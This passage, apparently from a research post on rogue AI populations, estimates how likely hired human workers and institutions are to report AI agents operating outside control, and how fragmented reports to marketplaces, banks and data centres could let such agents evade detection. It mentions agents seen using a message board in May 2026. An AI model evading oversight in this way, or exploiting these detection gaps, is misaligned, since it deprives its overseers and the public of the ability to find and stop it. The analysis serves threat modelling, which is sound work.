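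Nobody has measured the chance that a hired worker reports an AI client. RentAHuman's listings suggest that many people will apply for dubious jobs, but applicants are the people least likely to object. A fairer test would be to hire a random group of workers for a harmless job that looks suspicious and count how many tell someone. Researchers could also tell half of the workers that their employer is an AI, to see whether that changes how many report it.

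A report matters only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The example's rate of 0.002 per outsider could mean that 1% of outsiders report in a given year and that one report in five leads to action. If the authorities acted on every report, the larger AI population's chance of survival with 500 outsiders would fall from 0.11 to 0.002. With 100 outsiders it would be back at 0.11, so a fivefold rise in the share of reports acted on would exactly offset a fivefold fall in the number of people the agents needed.

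METR argues that fraud teams and police would make it difficult for an AI population to survive, but this assumes that the teams and police respond well. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board in May 2026 and let them carry on, and North Korean workers went on using names that investigators had already passed to the authorities. Reports about an AI population might be especially easy to misread, because each would reach a different organisation. A marketplace might receive a complaint about an unpaid job, a bank might notice an odd transfer, and a data centre might find a customer using a false name. Each organisation could close one account as ordinary fraud without learning about the other two cases.
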